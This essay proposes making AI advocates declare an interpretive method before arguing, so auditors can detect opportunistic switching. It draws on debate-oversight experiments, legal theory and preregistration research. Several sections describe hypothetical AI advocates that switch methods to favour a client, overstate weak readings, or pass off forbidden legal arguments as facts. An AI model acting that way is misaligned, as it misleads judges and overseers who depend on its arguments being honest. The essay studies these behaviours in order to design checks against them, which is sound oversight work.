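# Requiring AI Advocates to Declare an Interpretive Method Before They Argue

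## What the check is and where the idea comes from

An AI advocate is an AI system assigned to argue for one side's reading of a legal text before a judge, who may be a person or another AI system. Before the advocate argues, whoever runs the proceeding can require it to declare its interpretive method, which is a rule for which sources count in reading a legal text and in what order. Once the declaration is on record, an auditor can compare the advocate's arguments across many cases and see whether it keeps to the method when the method hurts its side.

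An invented example shows what the check is meant to catch. A charter contains the sentence "Every order shall be published before it takes effect", and an AI advocate always argues for the administrator who issues the orders. In Case 1, the administrator handed an order to everyone it affected but never published it. The advocate argues from purpose that the order stands, because publication exists so that people know what binds them, and these people knew. In Case 2, the administrator published an order in a register that nobody reads. The advocate now argues from the words that the order stands, because the charter requires publication and the order appeared in the register. Each argument is reasonable on its own, so a judge who hears only one of the cases has no reason to object. But the advocate changed its method between the cases, and if both arguments are accepted, the administrator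 wins each time.

### What an advocate would have to declare

Textualism means reading a law by the ordinary meaning of its words in context. Most speakers would say that printing an order in a register is publishing it, but that handing copies to the people concerned is not, so a consistent textualist working for the administrator loses Case 1 and wins Case 2. Purposivism means reading a law so that it serves the purpose its makers enacted it for. If they wanted people to know their obligations, a consistent purposivist working for the administrator wins Case 1, because the people concerned knew theirs, and loses Case 2, because nobody read the register.

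Originalism means reading a constitution according to what its words meant when it was adopted. It gives no answer in the charter cases until somebody looks at the history. If "publish" was used then to mean making a thing known to those concerned, by crier or by letter, the administrator wins Case 1 and probably loses Case 2. If it meant entry in an official register, the results are reversed. An advocate that declares originalism without saying what history it relies on can therefore still choose its result case by case. The constitutional scholar Michael Dorf makes a broader charge against the US Supreme Court in *What SCOTUS Could Learn From the New Constitution for Claude*, an essay on the blog Dorf on Law. He argues that originalism settles so little in the contested cases that it often masks the justices' own values. Dorf is an avowed critic of originalism, but purposivists face a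 similar problem, since most laws have several purposes and an advocate can pick among them.

The declaration also needs a stance on precedent, which is a rule for when to follow earlier decisions that the method would have decided differently. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, uses an old dictionary definition of a precedent as an earlier case that people may take as an example or rule for later ones, and adds that a system of precedent sometimes makes judges follow decisions they disagree with. Suppose an earlier court had held that delivery by hand counts as publication under the charter. Under textualism, the administrator now wins Case 1 if the advocate always follows precedent, but loses if the advocate follows only correct precedents. Both positions are consistent, but an advocate that declared textualism without a stance on precedent could cite the earlier decision when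 it helps and call it a mistake when it doesn't.

### Why look at consistency at all

Most AI advocates so far have appeared in experiments on debate, an oversight method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. The instructions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) are typical. They give each debater a statement to defend over three rounds, make winning its primary objective, and forbid it to concede. If an advocate with these instructions changes its interpretive method to suit its side, it is following them.

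Courts have started to use language models too, though so far mostly not to argue for a side. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) describes scholars, judges and lawyers who have given language models legal materials and asked them real interpretive questions. One of them, the US appeals judge Kevin Newsom, asked models about key terms in cases before him. He asked as a neutral party, whereas a litigant's system would interpret the text on behalf of one side.

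A judge may be able to check a factual claim by looking it up. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, studied legal questions that can't be settled this way. They took 15 appeals on which the judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, and treated the dissent as a sign that competent lawyers disagree about the answer. Four language models wrote arguments for both sides of every case, and 20 judge set-ups then decided cases on pairs of arguments from different models. Each model's arguments were randomly assigned to a side, so a judge unaffected by the advocacy would have sided with each advocate half the time. Suttle and Lillis measured the distance from that even split as |m₁ − m₂| / 2n, where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins in n trials. A score of 0 means the advocate's identity made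 no difference, and an advocate that wins three quarters of the time produces a score of 0.25.

Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the judges scored between 0.08 and about 0.2. According to Suttle and Lillis, this means that stronger advocates typically won 58% to 71% of the time. The strongest advocate beat the weakest from 63% to over 90% of the time, depending on the judge. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the trial, so the exact figures will be out of date. A low score did not necessarily mean good judgment. A judge model might resist advocates because it assesses the question independently, or because it cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one and relies on something irrelevant, such as the order of the arguments. Follow-up tests suggested that the second explanation applied to some models.

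Consistency is attractive because a judge with these limits can still check it. The judge can notice that the advocate argued from purpose in Case 1 and from the words in Case 2 without knowing what "published" means in the charter. This takes only two transcripts and the ability to tell one kind of argument from the other. Consistency is a proxy for correctness, though, since an advocate can be consistently wrong.

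Inconsistency need not be deliberate. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) collects studies in which people in different legal roles saw the same facts differently and found evidence more credible when it suited their side. AI systems can be inconsistent even when they have no side to argue. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, asked five language models to judge whether AI behaviour complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's written principles for its model Claude. Without guidance, the models tended to read the rules broadly, but most of them read a few rules narrowly. Some switching between methods is therefore ordinary noise, so a check has to test whether the switching matches what the advocate's client needs.

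### The legal ancestors

Lawyers demanded this of judges long before AI advocates existed. In *Toward Neutral Principles of Constitutional Law*, a lecture at Harvard, Wechsler (1959) argued that a court must rest its decisions on reasons that go beyond the immediate result. He proposed testing a principle on other cases, "preferably those involving an opposing interest". The two charter cases are such a pair because a judge who adopts either method helps the administrator in one case and the administrator's opponent in the other. Wechsler also wanted the relative weight of text, history and precedent to follow standards that apply beyond the case at hand, which is close to what a declaration should specify.

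Wechsler's examples of failure still hold up. New England attacked a trade embargo on the same constitutional ground that the South later used to resist New England's tariff. Jefferson defended the Louisiana Purchase with the kind of broad reading of national power he had opposed when he attacked the Bank. The most useful example for an auditor is an apparent inconsistency that could be principled. Justice Benjamin Curtis dissented in the Dred Scott case of 1857, maintaining that a free Black man could be a citizen and that Congress could forbid slavery in a territory. In 1862 he wrote that Lincoln's Emancipation Proclamation was unconstitutional. The historian of his Harvard class treated the two positions as inconsistent. Wechsler thought a person could hold both on principle, and that the historian had asked only whether Curtis helped or hindered the freeing of the slaves. An auditor who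 scores outcomes and ignores reasons will make the same mistake.

Wechsler's principle led him to criticise the reasoning of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision against school segregation, a position many readers would not accept. *Neutral Principles in the 1950's* sets out to explain how he came to believe that defending freedom also required defending the legality of racial domination. *On Neutral and Preferred Principles* argues that his critique is still relevant and important, and uses a 2007 school case to illustrate this. Whichever paper is right about Wechsler, someone who applies a principle evenly may still have chosen a bad one.

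Wechsler was also talking about courts, not AI advocates. He accepted that politicians use principles as tools, and he admitted that as a government lawyer he had once argued for a narrow view of the right to counsel that he no longer found convincing. The legal profession does not regard that as a disgrace, so asking an advocate to be as consistent as a judge needs some further argument.

Scalia (1989), in *The Rule of Law as a Law of Rules*, explains how stating a rule can constrain the person who states it. Scalia, then a justice of the US Supreme Court, wrote that when he announces a general rule as the basis of a decision, he binds the lower courts, and "I constrain myself as well". If the facts of the next case make his political preferences point the other way, he can no longer indulge them. A judge who decides "on balance" stays free to come out differently next time, and critics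 will find it very hard to prove the inconsistency. Scalia offers this as a practitioner's observation, without data, and he concedes that every general rule fits badly in some cases. The constraint also depends on critics who can notice inconsistency. Scalia repeats the common view that criticism by lawyers and academics is the only effective check on arbitrary judges, and an AI advocate has no such critics unless someone arranges for its arguments to be checked for consistency.

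The political theorist Jon Elster's work comes closest to the advocate's situation because it does not assume that the speaker is sincere. Elster studied the assemblies that wrote constitutions in Philadelphia in 1787 and in Paris from 1789 to 1791. Damele recounts in *Argumentative Hypocrisy and Constituent Debates* that Elster found even purely self-interested speakers feel pressure to argue from impartial principles, because such arguments persuade neutral listeners. Elster called this the civilizing force of hypocrisy. A speaker who has adopted an impartial argument is then under pressure to keep it because, Elster wrote, he will look opportunistic if he drops it once it stops serving his needs.

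In *Alchemies of the Mind* (1997), Elster described two constraints on how people justify their positions. The consistency constraint penalizes them for being seen to give inconsistent justifications, and the imperfection constraint penalizes them for justifications that are too blatantly self-serving. An advocate whose declared method happened to win every foreseeable case for the administrator would look self-serving, so a shrewd one would declare a method that hurts its client a little and helps it a lot. Both constraints work only if somebody imposes the penalty. *The Function of Hypocrisy Norms* formally models the norm against hypocrisy as a way to create trust where people can talk deceitfully and opportunistically. Human speakers grow up under that norm, but for an AI advocate someone has to build the penalty into the procedure or the training.

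The US Solicitor General, who argues for the federal government in the Supreme Court, is the one advocate in human courts with a long enough record to show how the norm operates. Lemos and Widiss (2025), in *The Solicitor General, Consistency, and Credibility*, found 131 cases, from 1892 to the Court's 2022 term, in which the office rejected a legal argument the government had made before. Justices often criticise the office for this, but Lemos and Widiss are sceptical of the criticism. Many reversals followed changes in the law or in society, or disagreements between agencies, and they say the Court has never explained why consistency should count in an argument's favour. They trace the intuition that it should to a belief that every legal question has one fixed answer. This is a serious objection to treating any change of position as a sign of bad faith. It is a weaker objection to a check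 that looks for changes that repeatedly favour the client, because such a pattern is suspicious even if the law has no fixed answers.

### Deterring, detecting and weighing

The people who impose a declaration might want three different things from it, and each needs different conditions.

They might want to deter opportunism. Then the advocate must have reason to expect that it will be worse off after a departure, meaning an argument that relies on a source, ranking or exception its declaration does not allow. In the charter example, deterrence has worked if a textualist advocate makes the best textual argument it can find in Case 1 and loses. Deterrence also makes honest changes of mind harder. Damele describes a delegate to Italy's constituent assembly, Amintore Fanfani, who opened the way to a compromise by retreating from a motion he had signed. He did so in a closed commission, and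 Damele doubts that he could easily have done it in public.

Detection happens after the arguments and requires many cases, because a single departure from the declared method may be noise or may have a good reason. An auditor looks for selective departure, where the advocate departs from the method more often when following it would hurt the advocate's side. The advocate has to know about the audit to be deterred by it, but detection works better if the advocate cannot tell which of its cases the auditor will compare.

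Helping the judge weigh an argument is the hardest of the three to justify. If an advocate in Case 1 declares textualism and then argues from purpose, the judge learns something about the advocate. The argument is still as good as it would be from anyone else, and a judge who can assess it on its merits should do so. The mismatch matters when the judge has to take something on trust, such as the advocate's assurance that purpose outranks wording in charters of this kind.

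No published trial seems to have tested the whole scheme, in which AI advocates declare a method and an auditor compares their arguments across cases, but researchers have studied the parts separately. Suttle and Lillis come closest, but their advocates declared nothing, so switching methods would break no commitment. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), one debater committed to a conclusion rather than a method before arguing. It stated which of two stances it would defend, and its opponent had to argue the other. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) checks whether simulated justices point out inconsistency in an advocate's latest remark, but only within a single hearing. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal reasoning tests for language models, covers detection by testing whether models can recognise when a court is relying on plain meaning or on dictionaries.

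The most encouraging work is by He and colleagues, who gave five models set methods of interpretation, including one modelled on textualism and one on purposivism. They tested the five rules that had divided the models most across 5,000 real conversations. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no method to follow, though methods helped more with some rules than with others. However, the models were acting as judges and had no client who stood to lose.

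## Deciding who must declare a method, and when

If the rules about declarations are loose, an AI advocate can honor every declaration it makes and still use whichever method suits its client. Whoever runs the proceeding has to decide whom a declaration binds, who picks the method, and how much the advocate may know about the case when it commits to one.

### Who is bound

An operator can run many copies, called instances, of one language model at once, each with its own instructions and its own record of the conversation. A declaration that binds only one instance does little to stop the administrator from switching methods between cases. One instance could declare purposivism and win Case 1 for the administrator, and a fresh instance could declare textualism and win Case 2, without either departing from its declaration.

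Requiring every instance of a model to follow the same method is too broad a rule. One model often argues both sides of a case, as each of the four models in Suttle and Lillis's trial did. Such a model has to defend opposite conclusions, so it can be consistent only in its method. If that method is textualism, the judge in Case 1 hears two textualists, neither of whom may rely on the fact that everyone affected already knew about the order. A company that sells its model to thousands of litigants would also be choosing the method for all of them.

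Human lawyers have met a version of this difficulty. Anderson (2006), in *Legal Doubletalk and the Concern with Positional Conflicts*, describes how Matthew Hale Carpenter, a lawyer and US senator, argued two Supreme Court cases in 1872 about the same clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which protects the privileges and immunities of citizens. He first represented Myra Bradwell, a woman whom Illinois had refused to admit to the bar, and argued that the clause opened every profession to every citizen. Two weeks later he defended a butchering monopoly granted by Louisiana, and argued that the clause protected only fundamental rights, such as the right to travel. He won the monopoly case but lost Bradwell's, in which the Court relied almost entirely on the monopoly decision it had issued the day before.

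Carpenter contradicted himself, but no single client gained from both positions, and his victory for Louisiana led to Bradwell's defeat. The administrator in the charter example, by contrast, gains every time the method changes. So an audit should examine one client's advocate over many disputes. The declaration attaches to the client's side, whichever model or instance is arguing for it. An operator can then run a single model for both the administrator and the challenger, and give each instance its own client's declaration along with its instructions.

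This approach has drawbacks. Somebody has to keep a register of clients, and an administrator might try to escape its declaration by litigating through a subordinate office. The burden also falls on frequent litigants, since a person who appears once has no second case to compare with the first. A one-time litigant's declaration can bind that side only for the length of the dispute, including any appeal. That is enough for an opponent to hold the advocate to its declared method before the judge, but it gives an auditor nothing to compare across disputes.

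### Who picks the method

If each side picks its own method, the judge hears the charter read in more than one way, which is useful when nobody has settled how to read it. But if the sides choose again for each dispute, the administrator's advocate will declare purposivism in Case 1, the challenger's will declare textualism, and both will keep fully to their declarations. The judge will then have to decide which method is right, and the declarations don't help with that.

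Self-selection works better when the declaration carries over, so that the administrator's advocate has to keep using purposivism in Case 2. But carrying declarations over can also leave both advocates with methods that favour the other side, as happens in Case 1 if the administrator's advocate is already committed to textualism and the challenger's to purposivism.

A shared method lets the judge compare arguments made under the same rules. It also makes disagreement over the reading less likely to come from a difference in method, which is consistent with He and colleagues' finding that models given a set method tended to disagree less. In the charter cases, however, a shared method nearly decides the result, so the two sides will fight over the method as hard as they would have fought over the case, unless they agree on it before they know whom it helps. A shared method is easiest to justify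 where the court already has one.

The judge could also assign the methods. For research, random assignment is the cleanest design because the client's interest cannot influence the choice. When two methods favor opposite sides, the advocate gets the unhelpful one half the time. But the audit then tests only whether the advocate follows a method it was told to use, and a real client might object, with some justification, to losing a case on a coin toss. Having the judge choose after reading the file is worse than either random assignment or the client's choice, because picking the method may amount to picking the winner. Outside experiments, it seems better to let the client choose and then hold it to that choice over many disputes.

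### How much the advocate may know when it commits

Timing matters because an advocate that already knows its side can choose the method that favors it. Suppose the advocate declares a method for Case 1, both sides have to argue under it, and it settles the result. Let q be the chance that the advocate ends up representing the administrator. The advocate wins with probability q if it declares purposivism and 1 − q if it declares textualism, a difference of 2q − 1. When a coin decides the sides, q is one half and the difference is zero, so the advocate has no selfish reason to prefer either method. When the advocate always represents the administrator, q is 1, and it decides the result by choosing the method.

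Requiring the advocate to commit to a method after it has seen the case but before it knows its side therefore suits experiments and training, where the operator can assign sides at random. This timing also lets the advocate choose a method that fits the text. It has no effect on an advocate with a permanent client, since that advocate knows its side before the case arrives.

Such an advocate has to commit to a method before it sees the case. Even then, it may work out which method tends to favor administrators in general, and no rule about timing can prevent that. The method it commits to may also suit some laws much better than others. An advocate that declared textualism with ordinary statutes in mind could later have to interpret a badly drafted charter full of gaps.

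Declaring a method after the advocate knows both the case and its side is the weakest arrangement. The advocate can read the file, see which method favors its side and declare that one. An opponent can still hold it to the declaration for the rest of the dispute, and an auditor can look for a suspicious pattern in the declarations. But keeping to the method then doesn't mean much, because the advocate chose one that was unlikely to hurt its case.

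### What happens when people commit early

The experiment that most resembles this choice comes from research on hiring. Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) asked people to evaluate male and female applicants for jobs associated with one gender, such as police chief. Participants changed their view of what the job required to favor whatever credentials the man had, though they did not rate him as tougher or the woman as less capable. In the experiment that tested commitment, participants who settled their hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender did not discriminate. The hiring criteria correspond to an interpretive method, and the applicant's gender corresponds to the side an advocate has to defend.

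That result is less secure than it used to be. In 2020, *Creative destruction in science*, by Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann, reported a much larger study that reused materials from the first of the 2005 experiments and from a later one. Male evaluators slightly preferred women (−0.128 standard deviations, where positive numbers mean a preference for men), and female evaluators showed almost no preference (0.018). Of 194 scientists who forecast the results, 184 had expected male evaluators to discriminate against women. Participants who considered themselves highly objective did shift their hiring criteria, but in favour of the female candidates. The study therefore did not reproduce the bias that commitment was supposed to remove. It did not repeat the experiment on commitment, so it doesn't show that early commitment fails.

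Better evidence comes from Ebersole's doctoral dissertation, *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*. In one experiment, which Tierney and colleagues reanalysed, participants read about studies that compared day care with care at home. Some of the studies assigned children to groups at random, others matched them statistically, and the two methods gave opposite answers. Participants who had made no commitment tended to reject the method and findings of a study that contradicted what they already believed. Among participants who had to say which method was more valid before they saw any results, the effect of prior belief disappeared.

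An assigned goal, rather than a belief, pulls an advocate away from its method, so the study's finding may not apply to advocates. Some parents in Ebersole's sample were in a comparable position. They thought home care was better but used day care, or expected to, so they had reason to hope the research would find day care just as good. An earlier, smaller experiment had found that such people favoured whichever method gave the answer they hoped for, but in Ebersole's sample they favoured the method that supported their belief. Because these parents showed no wishful thinking, the study can't show whether early commitment reduces it. Early commitment seems to help people whose beliefs would otherwise sway them. Whether it helps someone who simply wants a particular answer, which is closer to the advocate's situation, remains an open question.

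Declarations have also been tried in everyday scientific practice, on a much larger scale. Researchers who preregister a study publish their hypotheses, design or planned analysis before they collect or analyse the data. One aim is to prevent p-hacking, or trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. An advocate does something similar by switching from text to purpose when the text doesn't support their side.

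Preregistration has a discouraging record. Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of preregistration in psychology*, compared 300 psychology papers with their preregistrations and found frequent undisclosed deviations, mostly in data collection, statistical models and the exclusion of observations. This was so even though the papers had all received a preregistration badge from a journal or a prize from the Center for Open Science. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* newsletter reported an analysis in which only 15 of 92 published studies had fully followed their plans. Sandoval-Lentisco (2025), in *Preregistration of Psychology Meta Analyses*, found that most deviations in that field were also undisclosed, with a median of eight.

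In *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues tested whether the plans reduced p-hacking by matching 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that had no preregistration. If the plans worked, the preregistered studies should have had fewer significant results and smaller effects, but neither difference appeared. The estimated association with statistical significance was 0.01, with a 99% confidence interval from −0.56 to 0.59. That interval is wide enough to include a modest benefit, and matching is a poor substitute for random assignment because researchers who preregister may differ in other ways. Their samples, for example, were larger, averaging about 960 participants against 537. Still, the results are disappointing for anyone who expected the declaration alone to change behaviour.

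In response, the journal *Psychological Science* has stopped awarding its preregistration badge and will examine preregistered studies more closely, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *When Things Don't Go According to Plan*. Methodologists disagree about how much a plan is worth once researchers depart from it. *Best Laid Plans*, a guide to reporting deviations, treats perfectly followed plans as the exception and maintains that preregistration keeps its value if researchers openly document their deviations. Rubin (2024), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy*, argues that when deviations are allowed, preregistration does not help readers judge how severely a study tested its hypothesis.

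Both positions are partly right about AI advocates. An advocate that may depart from textualism whenever it offers a reason commits itself to little by declaring textualism. But an auditor who has both the declaration and the argument can at least count the departures and see whom they helped, which would be impossible without the declaration.

The operator of an AI advocate can also control what the advocate sees before it declares a method. The operator can start a fresh instance that has never seen the case file, and withhold the file until the declaration is on record. A journal, by contrast, usually can't tell whether researchers looked at their data before they wrote their plan. Withholding the file ensures that the advocate declares its method before seeing the case, at least if the case was not in the model's training data, but it doesn't ensure that the advocate follows that method.

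### Human lawyers are free to switch

The main objection to the scheme is that courts require nothing like this of human lawyers. Rule 8(d) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party state as many claims or defences as it has, even if they are inconsistent. The administrator's lawyer in Case 1 could argue that handing out copies counts as publication, and that if it doesn't, the order should stand anyway because everybody knew about it.

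Switching methods between cases is just as normal. Lawyers call it a positional conflict when they argue opposite sides of a legal question for different clients in unrelated cases. Anderson describes a lawyer who relies on legislative intent despite a clear text in one case, and urges the court not to look past the text in another. Most lawyers would not find this worth remarking on. In her view, a lawyer who kept to one theory of statutory interpretation however much it hurt the client "would probably be viewed as inept".

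Anderson also argues that rules against positional conflicts hurt clients, especially poorer ones. A lawyer who may not argue both sides of a question has to turn away a client, probably one who doesn't bring regular business. She cites a large firm that was representing New York City without charge in a suit against gun manufacturers. The firm withdrew in 2004, citing potential positional conflicts with its long-standing clients. Legal experts thought its reasons were economic, and it had not actually had to make contradictory arguments. A strict rule gives such firms a respectable excuse to withdraw. It could also force public defenders to withdraw from cases where good lawyers are already scarce.

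Much of this argument depends on a lawyer being one person with limited hours. An operator can give the administrator one instance and the challenger another, each with its own declaration, so neither side loses its advocate. The existing rules on positional conflicts also have a different purpose from a declared method, which is meant to protect the judge. The American Bar Association's 1983 guidance allowed lawyers to take opposing positions in different trial courts, but warned against doing so in appellate courts at the same time. A 1993 ethics opinion rejected that distinction because even a trial court's decision could influence the next case. Both were meant to prevent the kind of harm to a client that Bradwell suffered when Carpenter won his other case.

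The objection is partly right, because a client whose advocate has declared a method will sometimes lose a case that an unbound advocate would have won. That loss is unfair if the other side is free to argue anything, so declarations should bind both sides or neither. The pleading rule is also partly justified. A judge who hears two inconsistent arguments in one hearing can see the inconsistency and discount it, while the judge in Case 2 may not know what the same advocate argued in Case 1. A declaration could therefore allow arguments in the alternative as long as the advocate labels them.

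Anderson accepts that taking contradictory positions damages a lawyer's credibility, even though everyone knows that lawyers argue for whoever hires them. Students in moot court competitions can argue both sides within hours without anyone thinking less of them. She writes that in a real court, something about the lawyer's performance requires "at least a semblance of loyalty to the argument".

The freedom to switch looks least attractive when one powerful client uses it repeatedly. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, which was named after a 1984 case and overruled by the Supreme Court in 2024, US courts deferred to the responsible agency's reading of an unclear statute as long as that reading was permissible. In 2023, Yeatman and Dynar's *The Justice Department's Two Faces on the Chevron Two-Step* described six cases in which the department argued for deference in the lower courts, then played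 down or dropped the argument in the Supreme Court.

In *Barton v. Barr*, the department told an appeals court that its interpretation was entitled to *Chevron* deference, then told the Supreme Court that it did not claim any. In the litigation over workplace safety rules that reached the Court in 2022, it asked the Sixth Circuit for substantial deference but did not mention deference in its Supreme Court brief. The contrast was sharpest in *Preap*, an immigration case, where the department described the statute to the Ninth Circuit as ambiguous, which it had to be for the department to receive deference, but told the Supreme Court that its own reading was "unambiguously correct".

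Yeatman and Dynar believe that this preserved the doctrine. The Supreme Court had not applied *Chevron* since 2016, and at least four justices had expressed doubts about it. By not relying on deference there, the department gave the Court fewer chances to limit the doctrine, and kept winning with it in the lower courts. They compare the department to what sociologists of law call "repeat players", litigants who appear in court so often that the rules can matter more to them than any single case.

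Their evidence should be discounted somewhat. Both worked at the Pacific Legal Foundation, which litigates against government agencies, and they selected six cases without counting those in which the department argued the same way in both courts. In at least three of the six, a new administration took office between the two arguments, so some of the switching may reflect a change of policy, as with many of the Solicitor General's reversals. Some may also be ordinary advocacy, since any competent lawyer drops an argument that the judges dislike.

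Leaving out an argument would not be a departure under most declarations either. Calling the same statute ambiguous and then unambiguous is harder to excuse, but it is a change of mind about the text, which a declaration of method alone might not catch. The example still counters the claim that inconsistency is harmless because all lawyers practise it. Anderson is concerned about clients who might lose their lawyer. The Justice Department faces no such risk, and in all six cases the government sought a reading it favoured.

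### When the method favours the other side

Suppose the administrator's advocate has declared textualism and must argue Case 1. It is instructed to win, but its declared method favours the challenger. The operator has to decide beforehand whether the instructions or the declaration takes priority. Otherwise, a model trained to win will probably put winning first.

The advocate could concede, which is honest and saves the judge trouble. But debate instructions typically forbid this for good reason, since an advocate that gives up early leaves the judge with the case for only one answer. The advocate may also be wrong to concede, for instance if it has overlooked an older use of the word "publish". It does less damage to admit only that the administrator loses on the ordinary meaning of the words, without agreeing that ordinary meaning is the right test.

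The advocate could also argue the facts. An interpretive method governs how to read the charter, not whether a clerk also pinned the order to the door of the town hall. If the clerk did, the administrator may win even under textualism, and the advocate should be free to prove it. The risk is that the advocate will present a forbidden argument as a description of events. Anderson notes how hard it is to separate law from fact, and gives the example of whether a shoe is a deadly weapon. Here, it is a fact that everyone received a copy of the order, but concluding that the order was therefore published requires interpreting the charter. An advocate under pressure will be tempted to present that conclusion as a fact too. It may also be tempted to exaggerate the evidence, since that is now its only way to win.

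The remaining option is to present the best reading the method allows and state how strong it is. A textualist advocate could argue that "publish" sometimes means making something known to the people concerned, and add that most speakers would not use the word that way for handing out copies. It could also estimate the chance that the judge will accept the reading, such as 20%. Over many cases, the operator can compare these estimates with the judges' decisions. If readings the advocate rated at 20% succeed about a fifth of the time, its assessments deserve some trust.

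This goes well beyond what human lawyers owe a court. US lawyers must disclose binding precedent that goes directly against their client, but they need not volunteer that their own argument is weak, and a client might reasonably refuse an advocate that did so. For AI advocates, this still seems the best default. The judge hears something from both sides, the client gets whatever argument the declared method can honestly support, and the auditor has a record to score.

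If the operator rewards only victories, an advocate will learn to overstate weak readings or abandon its method. In science, registered reports partly remedy the same problem. A journal reviews the hypotheses and methods before anyone collects data, and agrees to publish regardless of the results. An operator could likewise score the advocate on how well it argued within its declared method and how accurately it rated its own argument, not on the judge's verdict.

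## Writing a declaration specific enough to be tested

An operator can score how well an advocate argued within its declared method only if the declaration distinguishes arguments that belong to the method from those that don't. Declaring "I am a textualist" barely distinguishes them.

The advocate in the charter example can call itself a textualist and still win both cases with arguments from a textualist handbook. *Reading Law*, by Scalia and Bryan Garner, sets out dozens of canons, or rules of thumb for reading legal texts. He et al. reproduce some of them. When the words permit more than one reading, one canon favours a reading that furthers the document's purpose. In Case 1, the advocate can argue that "publish" sometimes means making something known to the people concerned, and that this reading serves the charter's purpose. Another canon forbids adding anything to what the text states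 or reasonably implies. In Case 2, the advocate can argue that the charter requires publication and doesn't mention readers.

The label "textualism" doesn't settle which sources count. Gluck (2011), in *Statutory Interpretation Methodology as “Law”*, describes state courts that start with the text but turn to legislative history, the record of a law's drafting and debate, if the text is unclear. She calls this a form of textualism, although many federal textualists refuse to consider legislative history. Federal textualists also rely heavily on substantive canons, which are policy presumptions such as lenity, the rule that an unclear criminal law should be read in the defendant's favour. The state courts she studied turn to these canons last.

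Gluck also cites the legal theorist Karl Llewellyn, who argued in 1950 that every canon has a counter-canon that undermines it. The legal scholar Anita Krishnakumar has since studied how opposing Supreme Court justices use the same canons against each other. So an advocate that lists its canons without saying how it will apply them may have committed itself to very little.

Bruhl (2020), in *Eager To Follow*, distinguishes the goals of interpretation from what he calls operative propositions, which people can agree on even when they disagree about the goals. These propositions settle whether a canon exists, when it applies and how much weight it has, which tool takes priority, and when a judge may consult sources outside the text. He points out that judges decide tort cases without sharing a theory of tort law. "Textualism" and "purposivism" are closer to goals, so a testable declaration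 has to consist mainly of operative propositions.

### What the declaration has to fix

The declaration should list every source the advocate may use, in order, and exclude everything else. Each entry should be narrow, because an advocate allowed to use "dictionaries" can look through several until it finds a definition of "publish" that helps its case. One of Bruhl's examples of an operative proposition allows only dictionaries from the period when the law was enacted. Naming a single edition would leave even less choice.

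An order of sources doesn't constrain an advocate that can move on to the next source whenever it likes. Ordered methods usually allow the next source when the text is "ambiguous" or "unclear", but Bruhl observes that this condition is itself vague. The Justice Department could call the statute in *Preap* ambiguous in one court and its own reading unambiguously correct in another. An advocate therefore needs a threshold that somebody else can check. For instance, the court could put the question to five language models that aren't told who the client is, and treat the text as clear if at least four give the same answer. This is a crude measure of clarity, since the models can all make the same mistake, but the advocate can't adjust it to suit its side.

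The declaration must also say whether canons help decide if the text is clear or apply only after that is decided. Bruhl describes a 2015 case in which the parties disagreed about this for a canon on reading general words in a list. The federal appeals court found no clear answer in the Supreme Court's precedents or its own.

Canons can also conflict. Under one canon, US courts read ambiguous statutes about Native American tribes in the tribes' favour, but under *Chevron* they also deferred to agencies on ambiguous statutes. If an agency read such a statute against a tribe, a court couldn't follow both rules. Bruhl cites opinions that describe the Ninth Circuit as putting the agency first and the Tenth Circuit as letting the canon prevail. Two advocates could declare the same two rules and argue for opposite results, so the declaration has to rank the rules.

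Purpose needs the most careful wording. If the charter's sentence exists so that people know which orders bind them, the administrator wins Case 1 and loses Case 2. If it exists so that people *can find out* which orders bind them, an open register may be enough even if nobody reads it, and the administrator wins both. If it exists to keep a permanent public record, the administrator loses Case 1 and wins Case 2. If the stated purpose is as general as promoting good government, either side can argue almost anything. An advocate that declares purposivism should therefore state the purpose of the particular provision before it sees a case. If it will deal with many laws, it can at least declare where it will look for a purpose, such as a law's preamble, and promise to use the most specific statement there.

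In its stance on precedent, the advocate should name the courts whose decisions it will follow and state whether it will follow them when they conflict with the text. The stance should also cover the reasons for those decisions. If an earlier court held that delivery by hand is publication because the people concerned had notice, an advocate not bound by that reason would cite the result in Case 1 and ignore the reason in Case 2.

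Some exceptions to a declared method are reasonable. Under the absurdity doctrine, for example, US courts sometimes disregard a provision if applying it would produce a result that no reasonable person could endorse. But an advocate who is about to lose will be tempted to call the result absurd. The declaration therefore has to list every exception and give each a trigger that others can check, so that any exception invented later counts as a departure from the method.

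Even a precise declaration is a poor test if the advocate would follow its rules without being required to. Bruhl adapts an example from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, in which someone who hates orange sherbet shows obedience by eating it on command, but someone who loves pistachio ice cream shows none by eating that. Bruhl thinks the best evidence that a method binds judges comes from artificial rules, such as which source comes first. Many canons describe how people read anyway, so judges would seem to follow them even if nothing required it. If an advocate declared only commonsense maxims, it could easily keep them, and an auditor would learn little from its success.

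### Oregon's three steps

In 1993, the Oregon Supreme Court adopted something close to such a declaration for itself. The case, *PGE v. BOLI*, was between the Portland General Electric company and the state's Bureau of Labor and Industries. The court set out three steps for reading any statute:

1. Read the text in context, including related statutes, and apply the canons that bear directly on how to read words, such as the rule against inserting what the legislature left out.
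2. If the legislature's intent is still unclear, and only then, consider the legislative history.
3. If it remains unclear after that, use general maxims of interpretation.

If the text was clear, the court did not look at legislative history even to double-check its reading.

The framework changed which sources the judges used. In the five years before it, according to Gluck, the court turned to legislative history or policy without first considering the text alone in more than half of its cases. Between 1993 and 1998, the court looked at legislative history in 33 of 137 statutory cases and reached the third step in 11. Between 1999 and 2006, it applied the framework about 150 times, looked at legislative history nine times and never reached the third step. That last count comes from Robert Wilsey, who wanted the court to scrap the framework. For comparison, the US Supreme Court used legislative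 history in 42% of its majority opinions between 1994 and 2002.

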